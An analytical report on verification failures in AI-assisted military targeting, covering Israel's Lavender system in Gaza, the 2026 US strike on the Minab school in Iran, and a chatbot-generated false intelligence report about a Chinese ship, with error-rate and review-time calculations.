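Commanders had created the shortage of time themselves by demanding more targets. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and said that officers lowered the score threshold on days when too few names met it. A source from the army's target division told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

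### The military's account and later testimony

The IDF (2024) says it is completely false that these tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful strikes. Its description, last updated in October 2026, presents Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not as a list of people whom forces may attack. It says a trained analyst must identify each target, may not rely on the database alone, and needs approval from an authorised intelligence officer. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that particular attack. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error.

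Both accounts could be largely true if some units ignored the rules, but they conflict directly on one point. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, while Abraham's sources say the score does this. The best evidence against the IDF's denial is a 2023 military lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav. The colonel described a tool that found people who resembled known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", but added that people make the final decisions.

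Three people also described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald republished. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military cut this to one when the war began, and some soldiers attacked people with none. One source said the only requirement at times was that the target be male. But the investigation also found that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, so 20-second checks were not universal.

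In *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, a 2025 Associated Press investigation published by the Irish Examiner, an officer who had used the systems described a ranking from 0 to 100. The three outlets' anonymous sources may overlap, so their reports may not be independent.

Abraham's sources disagree about how long this lasted. One said mass strikes on junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, which is about when others say the sweeping approval began. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked. Human Rights Watch notes in *Gaza* that it has not been possible to document when and where the military uses the tools, or how far it combines them with other intelligence.

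### What 30 errors in 300 can show

Suppose the sample was 300 names and reviewers found 30 of them wrong. A different random 300 would probably have contained a slightly different number. The standard error measures this variation:

**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300) ≈ 1.7 percentage points**

About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means a range of roughly 7% to 13%. A more exact method gives about 7% to 14%, so between 2,600 and 5,200 names on a list of 37,000 would be wrong, with 3,700 as the best estimate. The Lieber Institute at West Point similarly concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

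The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the list, so 300 names would be almost as informative about a list ten times as long. Halving the margin takes four times as many names. The method takes little work, since 300 checks of 20 minutes each take 100 hours. It also avoids distribution shift at first, because the sample comes from the list that officers intend to use.

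That advantage disappears if officers then change the threshold. Suppose the original list had 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 more, 30% of them wrong because their scores were lower. The full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19%, but the error rate from the old sample would still be 10%. Officers would need to check a new sample of the names to be added before deciding whether to lower the threshold.

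The longest list may have been less accurate than the sample. If 90% of its 37,000 names were right, it contained 33,300 real militants, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, but Lavender would then have had to find a very large share of both groups. B.'s simpler explanation is that officers sometimes defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and the machine then listed police officers and civil defence workers.

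The reviewers' own answers may also have been wrong. If they used the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. They were testing for affiliation with Hamas, a vague category that might include someone who had left the group or who helped it without pay. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers. Reviewers who defined affiliation the same way would have counted such workers as correct identifications.

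The army also could not learn its error rate from the strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to find out who had died. Abraham's sources say the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time, and often did not know whether the intended target was among the dead. Soldiers' own labels of the dead are a poor substitute. Common Dreams reports that a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer from the unit later testified that all but two were unarmed.

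### How many hours a real review would take

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. The Washington Post's sources said the targeting centre had a staff of about 300 soldiers early in the war. The last column below shows how long the list would take if all 300 reviewed names for eight hours a day, which overstates the centre's capacity because many of them had other work.

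| Time per name | Total hours | Time for 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | About 6 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,300 | About 5 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 11 weeks |
| 20 people for an eight-hour day | 5.9 million | Nearly 7 years |

The last row approximates the older procedure. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more approving a single strike. The army could not have done that for 37,000 people, but it could have spent 20 minutes on each.

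Reviewers also only had to check each name before the strike on that person, not the whole list before the first strike. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days. Working eight hours a day over that period, 300 reviewers could have spent 5.6 hours on each target, and 30 reviewers could have spent 34 minutes. Staff shortages alone therefore do not explain a 20-second check. Commanders set the limit by choosing how many targets they wanted and how many people they assigned to review them.

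### What 20 seconds can and cannot catch

A reviewer who listens for a man's voice will catch the mistake if a suspect has given his phone to his wife, but will approve the strike if he has given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had passed to another person. The check would also miss the error when Lavender flags a man who shares a militant's name and nickname, or a civil defence worker whose calls resemble a militant's.

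The check's benefit depends on how many of the wrong names belong to women. If one in five of 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, the check would remove 740 and leave 2,960, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

A reviewer with 20 minutes could open the file. One officer told the Associated Press that the system had misidentified a list of high-school students as potential militants. The only incriminating evidence in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which the officer recognised as a list of exam candidates. With more time, a reviewer could also listen to an intercepted call. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) explains that this takes an extra step, and quotes an officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to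 check translations.

Confirming a person's identity, even with certainty, does not show where he will be when the bomb lands. One of Abraham's sources described a suspect who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Reviewers therefore have to check location just before the strike, even if they confirmed identity days earlier.

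A short check can also falsely reassure people later in the process. According to the Washington Post's sources, senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human intelligence. If they saw only that someone had approved it, they could not tell a 20-second check from a five-hour one. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

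### Acting on one name because of an average

Nobody has published an error rate for analysts working by hand, so it is unclear whether Lavender was an improvement. One officer who had used it told Abraham that even if you did not know the machine was right about a target, "you know that statistically it's fine". B. trusted the machine more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The statistical argument is serious, because human analysts also make mistakes and an army that demanded certainty could never attack anyone. If analysts were wrong 15% of the time, a system that was wrong 10% of the time would put fewer innocent people on the list.

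Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends the system on grounds of time. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, Neustein argues that the hostages and foreign pressure for a shorter war left Israel too little time to vet everyone by hand, and that insisting on manual vetting might have led the army to use less precise methods. This argument is more persuasive for strikes on commanders who might control hostages than for strikes on junior suspects at home. Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive ones. The IDF says that the clear majority of its munitions in the war were precision-guided.

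Amoroso and colleagues object that an army that knows about a 10% error rate accepts that it will almost certainly attack people it has no right to attack. If errors are unrelated, the chance that 100 names are all correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, in the interview "Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system" (2026), also say that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

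But any large bombing campaign will kill some people by mistake, even after five hours of vetting per target, so the near-certainty of some error is not a sufficient objection. The objection is stronger when the army could have found many of the mistakes with reasonable effort. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and the figures above suggest that checks much longer than 20 seconds were feasible.

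The firing rule for air-defence crews, W ÷ (W + M), also counts against a 20-second check. Under that rule, a 90% chance of being right is enough only if killing the wrong person is no more than nine times as bad as sparing a real militant. A Patriot crew that holds fire may be killed within a minute, whereas an officer who postpones a strike on a junior suspect at home usually loses only an opportunity. A wrong strike also does more harm when the suspect's family is in the house.

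Better identification would not protect those families. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually. If the sources are right, most of the civilians killed under that allowance could have died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

An average error rate also hides differences between the people on the list. Suppose 30,000 of the names have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other 7,000 have a 44% chance. The average is still about 10%, but an officer who applies it to everyone will greatly underestimate the chance of error for those 7,000. If Lavender's scores separated the two groups reliably, reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 7,000 doubtful names. That would take about 2,300 hours, or one day's work for 300 people.

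## The strike on the Minab school: a check that was available and skipped

Reviewers in Gaza had to judge people by phone records and other indirect signs. In the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, the target was a building that commercial satellites had photographed for years. American forces hit the building, a primary school, on the first day of the war because their records still listed it as military.

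### The morning of 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. It stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026) said American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. School staff soon started calling parents to collect their children, but many children were still waiting when the missiles hit.

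The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, but witnesses cited by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, put it closer to 11:20. A teacher standing in the yard recalled that a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counted three. Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that a video of the attack appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. The Post's story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), notes that neither Iran nor Israel has that missile.

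Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Iranian officials had earlier spoken of at least 175 dead. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN story by Cohen, cites an earlier state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed, so the figure of 168 children may be a total mistaken for a count of children. Airwars' list has the best support because its researchers matched the names with independent sources.

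The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times story, reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. CENTCOM (US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war) had worked out the target coordinates from outdated data.

### A building changes and its record does not

The school building was once part of the base. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* explains that satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The Times also found in satellite images that watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

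The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the American database of potential targets. Each site has a numbered record, and one agency is responsible for keeping that record current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this building was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff. The record still classified the building as military. Sources disagree about what the Americans thought it was. One told the Post they thought it was a factory, another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and others have described a naval facility.

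One analyst noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that in 2019 the analyst entered a remark about it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

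That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and which people often have to update by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. Both are now in use, but the changeover is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. Historically, at least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks about images have not been connected to MIDB.

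MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals. Comparing the two kinds of list could have exposed a contradiction, but only if the school was on a no-strike list. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who assessed civilian harm, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the no-strike list was out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* adds that staff cuts halted updates to it.

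The age of the underlying evidence is unclear. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old images, but images of that age should have shown the fence, which was up by 2016, and the painted walls, which were visible from space by 2018. Either the Americans relied on something older, or whoever looked at the images was not looking for signs of a school. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the IRGC site next to the school was more than ten years old.

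Even a low rate of change produces errors in a long target list. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 military sites passes to civilian use each year, a rate invented for illustration. Among 1,000 records that nobody has checked for ten years, about ten would describe civilian buildings as military. If analysts had checked every record a year before the war, about one would be wrong. The number of wrong records grows almost in proportion to the time since the last check, and a planner cannot tell from the records which ones are wrong.

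### The warnings and the optional review

In July 2026 CNN reported that the target system carried messages telling commanders that the intelligence behind some Iranian targets was years out of date and "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted in Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*). A senior officer had to approve such a target before it could go on the strike list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary. Three sources said that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

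Before the war, analysts were hurrying to update thousands of records, starting with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Aydogan (2026) reports that this left fixed sites like the school largely unverified. The order made sense for protecting American forces, and CNN's sources said the targets updated first were also the most likely to be hit first. Yet the school was hit within about two hours of the war's start. Planners could have matched the order of checking to the order of attack by requiring a current check of every target on the first day's list, or by moving unchecked buildings to a later day.

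Aviation rules specify what a pilot must do when a satellite-navigation receiver cannot test its position, whereas in the target system a senior officer's approval was enough to proceed. The warnings may also have been too common to prompt much thought, since the same message about age on hundreds of records would give a commander no particular reason to worry about this building. The 2019 remark did give a reason to worry about it, but that remark was in the other tool.

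Several reviews could still have caught the mistake. Targets for US strikes normally go through nomination, legal review and approval, usually by a three-star commander. The commander may also order target vetting, a separate review of whether the intelligence behind each target is accurate. Reviewers look at new images and any disagreement about what a site is, so they might have come across the 2019 remark. Doctrine makes this review optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for a campaign's opening day would be "unthinkable". CENTCOM vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether anyone ordered the optional review.

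Specialists in preventing civilian harm could also have checked the Minab site, though their review was not mandatory either. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that no such specialist examined the site.

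### Several systems, one old observation

By the time a commander approved the strike, the building had appeared as military in the DIA's database, on CENTCOM's target list and in the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting platform. Lawyers would have reviewed it as a military site too. The target list and Maven took the classification from the DIA's record, and the lawyers were judging a description from the same record, so none of them independently confirmed it. If the record was wrong, all of them would be wrong together, as NORAD's screens were in November 1979.

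Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the error. It also warns that software such as Maven may have "laundered" the old label by making it look like a confident analytical finding. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA wrongly identified it as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

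Repeated reviews can be equally misleading. If an analyst opens a record, finds nothing inconsistent and marks it as reviewed, the record gets a recent date even though nobody has looked at the building. A database could prevent this by storing the date of the last observation separately from the date of the last edit. A commander could then check, for each source, when and how somebody last saw the site. If four systems all rely on the same image from before 2016, they provide only one observation.

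Staff cuts may have made such duplication more likely. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that military personnel now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. If Maven proposes a target from an old record and then assesses the surroundings from the same record, the assessment is not an independent check. An independent check would need recent images or other outside information.

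### Sources that could have contradicted the record

A Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found a lot of outside information about the school. It describes a school website with dozens of photographs of pupils and a local business listing with a picture of the school's sign. Satellite images showed playground markings and, in December 2025, what looked like people gathered in the yard.

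The times below are rough estimates for one trained analyst, since nobody has published measurements.

| Source | What it could show | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Recent satellite image from an archive | Painted walls, play markings, people in the yard | 5–10 minutes |
| Comparison with an image from 2013 | New fence, separate entrance, missing watchtowers | 5–10 minutes |
| Online map or business listing | A sign reading "Girls School" | About 5 minutes |
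| The school's website | Pupils, classrooms and an address | 5–10 minutes |
| The analyst's 2019 remark | A recorded doubt about the site | Seconds with linked systems, perhaps hours without |
| A new satellite image or drone flight | The site as it was that week | Hours to days |

An analyst could consult the first four sources in about half an hour. Checking the 1,000 or more targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours this way would have taken about 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 analysts. The Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional commands. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war, so 500 more would have been proportionate.

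These sources are harder to use than they seem in hindsight. Reuters knew the school's name, whereas a targeting analyst would have started with a set of coordinates. A business listing might not appear on a map at that spot, and many listings would be in Persian. The satellite images are the better starting point because an analyst can search for them by location. New images would also have been free of the fault in question because they do not depend on the old classification.

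A full update takes much longer than a half-hour check. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets with new images and other intelligence, and the most important ones took more than a year. A quick check can only show which targets need a closer look. It cannot establish what every building is for, and an enemy could put a false school sign on a barracks. But it would have been enough to take the Minab school off the first day's target list.

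### Whether AI was at fault

In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed those who compile target lists. The building had probably been on a list long before Maven existed, and analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

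In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. According to NDTV's account, the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with the other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected that. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that others are responsible for the data in the system and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

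These accounts are compatible. People created the old record and failed to correct it, and other people may have checked it less carefully because they thought software was checking it. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain". That goes further than the officials cited in the article, who also blamed haste, old intelligence and staff cuts.

If the officials are right about what CENTCOM personnel expected, the mistake resembled one on the *Gettysburg*, where the crew wrongly thought its identification equipment was working. Such a mistake is a false belief about what the tool does rather than automation bias, and the remedy is to tell people what the tool does not check. That explanation would not excuse commanders who had seen warnings that the data needed checking.

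Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. He adds that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Whether AI would avoid the error depends on what information it receives. A language model's summary of the MIDB record would still describe the building as military, perhaps more persuasively. A model that compared the site with a recent image might well have detected the playground, though a person might also have found it in ten minutes. AI would be more useful for checking thousands of records in this way when there are too few analysts.

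The Pentagon could test the claim by giving the current software only the records and images available on 27 February and seeing whether it flags the school. The test should cover the whole target list, because software that flagged every building would also flag this one. The results would need to include the number of false alarms and the time analysts took to resolve them.

### What the Pentagon has not published

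An Air Force general from outside CENTCOM led the main investigation and submitted the findings in April 2026. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been effectively complete for months, but the Pentagon still described it as under way and had not released the findings. Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts agree on the old data, but the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

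Officials have not said publicly who approved the target, what the warning on this record contained or whether that person saw it. It is also unclear whether Israeli intelligence helped select the target and whether anyone reassessed the site between missiles, although a minute between impacts would have left almost no time to do so.

The military assesses the damage from a strike in up to three stages, and in the third, analysts examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources said this stage almost always follows a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered it for Minab as of early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The sources also said that CENTCOM had restricted what investigators learned to a handful of officers, even though it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

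In July President Trump said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings that month. A separate letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) raised the preselected target lists and concerns an analyst had reportedly voiced in 2019.

### The duty to do everything feasible

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined that treaty, but according to Just Security's analysis, the rule also binds states as customary law. If attackers are unsure whether a place such as a school has a military use, they must presume that it does not.

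What is feasible depends on the time and resources available and on conditions in the field, so a crew with a minute to identify an incoming missile has to do less than a staff planning an attack on a building. Just Security says that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with this duty when the target is fixed and ordinary satellite images show its civilian use.

The officials' best defence is that they had little time. The administration had ordered an overwhelming assault meant to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and surprise has military value. The analysts who had to finish the lists did not choose the date, and they really were short of time.

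But the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste over planned targets differs from haste in combat, "especially when the operations are launched by choice". The law does not let an attacker make verification infeasible simply by setting an early deadline, because the duty would then protect civilians only when that suited the attacker. A date chosen for sound military reasons could still limit what is feasible for some targets, such as a missile launcher about to move.

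The school was not that kind of target. Analysts put fixed sites lower on their list partly because those sites posed less of a threat, and that was also a reason to attack them later. On the facts reported so far, commanders could have kept the date and the surprise of the attack and still left this building out of the first wave until someone had looked at a recent image.

Whether the failure was a crime depends partly on the legal standard. Just Security argues that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. It considers a military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* applies a broader standard, which also counts serious violations committed recklessly as war crimes. Recklessness involves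 ignoring a known risk, and commanders who approved targets despite the warnings knew that the data might be wrong, even if they did not know that the building was a school.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict.

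### What changed after the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more open sources and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the new functions have already found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they found or how many wrong records they missed.

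The approach is promising because software can quickly find the targets that need more human attention. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 old records wrongly described civilian buildings as military. Suppose the software flags nine of them and also 2% of the correct records, or about 20. Analysts would then need 58 hours to examine 29 sites at two hours each. Nearly a third of the flags would be correct, so analysts would have good reason to take them seriously. One civilian building would remain on the list unflagged, and staff might trust its record more than before because the software had checked it.

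Software that looks only for inconsistencies will find none between two documents copied from the same old record. CENTCOM's use of more open sources may therefore help more than better analysis of the same files. Commanders can still ignore a flag, as they reportedly ignored the warnings in February, unless the new procedures stop a strike until someone has resolved the flag.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike list, the old classification will remain in MIDB until someone changes it there, and another planner could draw up a new list from the same record. The analyst's 2019 remark never reached the target database because it stayed in a tool with no link to it. Each confirmed anomaly should therefore go straight to the agency responsible for that target's record, and the target should stay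 off every strike list until the agency has corrected the record.

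## The false report on a Chinese ship: chatbot output passed on as intelligence

People made the error at Minab years before any software repeated it. In spring 2026, during the same war, an error that originated with a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

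### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

An analyst at US Special Operations Command received information about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, the analyst gave this information to a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). The chatbot concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

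Commanders treated the report like any other and prepared to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that all four sources described this plan and that two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

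One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would probably have caused a serious dispute with China, but we can only guess whether it would have led to fighting. American intelligence has also been wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo without using AI. In 1993 the United States accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with China's agreement, and found none.

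### What nobody has established

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or a government system. Which kind of chatbot it was may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

It is also unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, as TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out. No one has explained what prompted officials to look again, either. They may always examine the evidence before a boarding, in which case the procedure worked, though very late, or the military may just have been lucky that one officer had doubts.

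Accounts differ on how the secret intelligence reached the chatbot. Ynetnews says it was stored in government databases and the system combined it with open sources, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied it. An analyst who supplied everything could have checked the answer by rereading that material. If the chatbot searched a database itself, it may have used records the analyst never saw, and checking its answer would have required a log of what it retrieved.

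### How the standard format hid the doubt

A manifest describes goods in a few words, and many goods have more than one use. Carbon fibre, for example, is used in bicycle frames and in centrifuges that enrich uranium. If a chatbot found carbon fibre on a manifest and an intercepted message linking the shipping company to a suspicious buyer, it might infer that the ship was carrying centrifuge parts. That inference could be wrong even if both records were accurate. Nobody knows whether the false report came about this way.

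Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, described this kind of inference in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In his invented example, an AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into an assessment of which military units are vulnerable, although "no single document contained that assessment". Lee was worried about secrets leaking, but such an assessment is also harder to check because a reviewer can't look it up in a source document. The reviewer has to work out which fact the inference depends on and check that.

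An analyst using a chatbot can see the question, the name of the tool and any cautious wording in the answer, such as "consistent with". A report written from that answer may leave all of this out. The people who received the ship report saw official language in a familiar format, which used to suggest that a trained person had spent time on the evidence. AI can now put an answer that nobody has examined into the same format in seconds.

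Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain their uncertainty or question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the data's origins.

As with Maven, people can use the time that software saves to check their work or to produce more. MeriTalk describes an AI agent, built for security officials at the 2026 football World Cup, that cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. But several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology adds to the pressure to produce and distribute reports quickly.

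Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, who had information about the manifest and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it, but it does not fit the commanders, who apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

A provenance record would have shown them. The invented example below is short enough to fit at the top of a report.

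| Claim | Where it came from | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is in the Middle East | Ship-tracking broadcast | Analyst, against a satellite image |
| The manifest lists this material | Information from the Pacific command | Analyst |
| The material is for nuclear weapons | Chatbot's inference | Nobody |
| Wording of the report | AI | Analyst |

The first row needs its own check because ships' broadcast positions can be false. But the operation depended on the third row, and a commander could read it in a few seconds and ask for a specialist in nuclear materials.

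### What the sourcing rules require

Two directives from the US Director of National Intelligence set the main standards for written analysis. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. It also defines words of probability numerically, such as "likely" for a 55–80% chance. Directive 206, also revised in 2015, requires analytic reports to cite their sources so that readers can trace and assess them.

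Both texts apply to the finished product and make no exception for paragraphs written by software, though neither mentions chatbots, which became widely used years later. Directive 203 also requires analysts to describe their methods. If a chatbot identified the cargo, that was the method, and under a fair reading, analysts should have disclosed it in any analytic report covered by the directive. It is not public whether the directive covered the ship report or what sources the report cited.

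The directives do not specify how to cite a model's inference or who must verify it before others act on it. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI output before using it in operational decisions, and that different parts of the military and intelligence community follow different instructions.

An AI-written report can also appear to follow the existing rules when it doesn't. A language model can write "likely" because reports usually contain that word, even though no one has estimated a probability of 55–80%, and it can add a neat list of references. An editor who checks only that the required parts are present will approve the report.

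### Fifteen thousand confirmations

Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several independent confirmations. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud who became US Central Command's first AI adviser in 2023, gave an example of how AI could make it worse. Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked outlet, reports the example second-hand from an interview published in autumn 2026.

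In Moore's example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area because a black pickup truck is parked nearby. They ask an AI system for evidence to support the suspicion instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm it, but the house may still be the wrong target. Even if every item is real, the system has selected only material that fits the suspicion, as the user asked.

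The Iranian article adds that many of those items might come from one original source, or from a chain of inferences that depend on one another. Its publisher has an obvious interest in criticising American targeting, but the point is correct, and Bayes' rule shows how much it matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the house is a military site before any reports arrive, and that a report suggesting it is one is twice as likely to exist if that is true than if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 2%. Ten reports with unrelated origins raise it to 91%, but ten copies of one report, or even 15,000, leave it at 2%.

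Even unrelated records can mislead someone who asks only for supporting evidence. If a database holds a million records about a town, and 1.5% of them loosely fit any house with a pickup truck outside, the system will find 15,000 for every such house. An officer could check by running the same search on a house known to be harmless. If that search returns 14,000 records, the 15,000 for the suspected house are hardly evidence. The check takes about as long as the original search.

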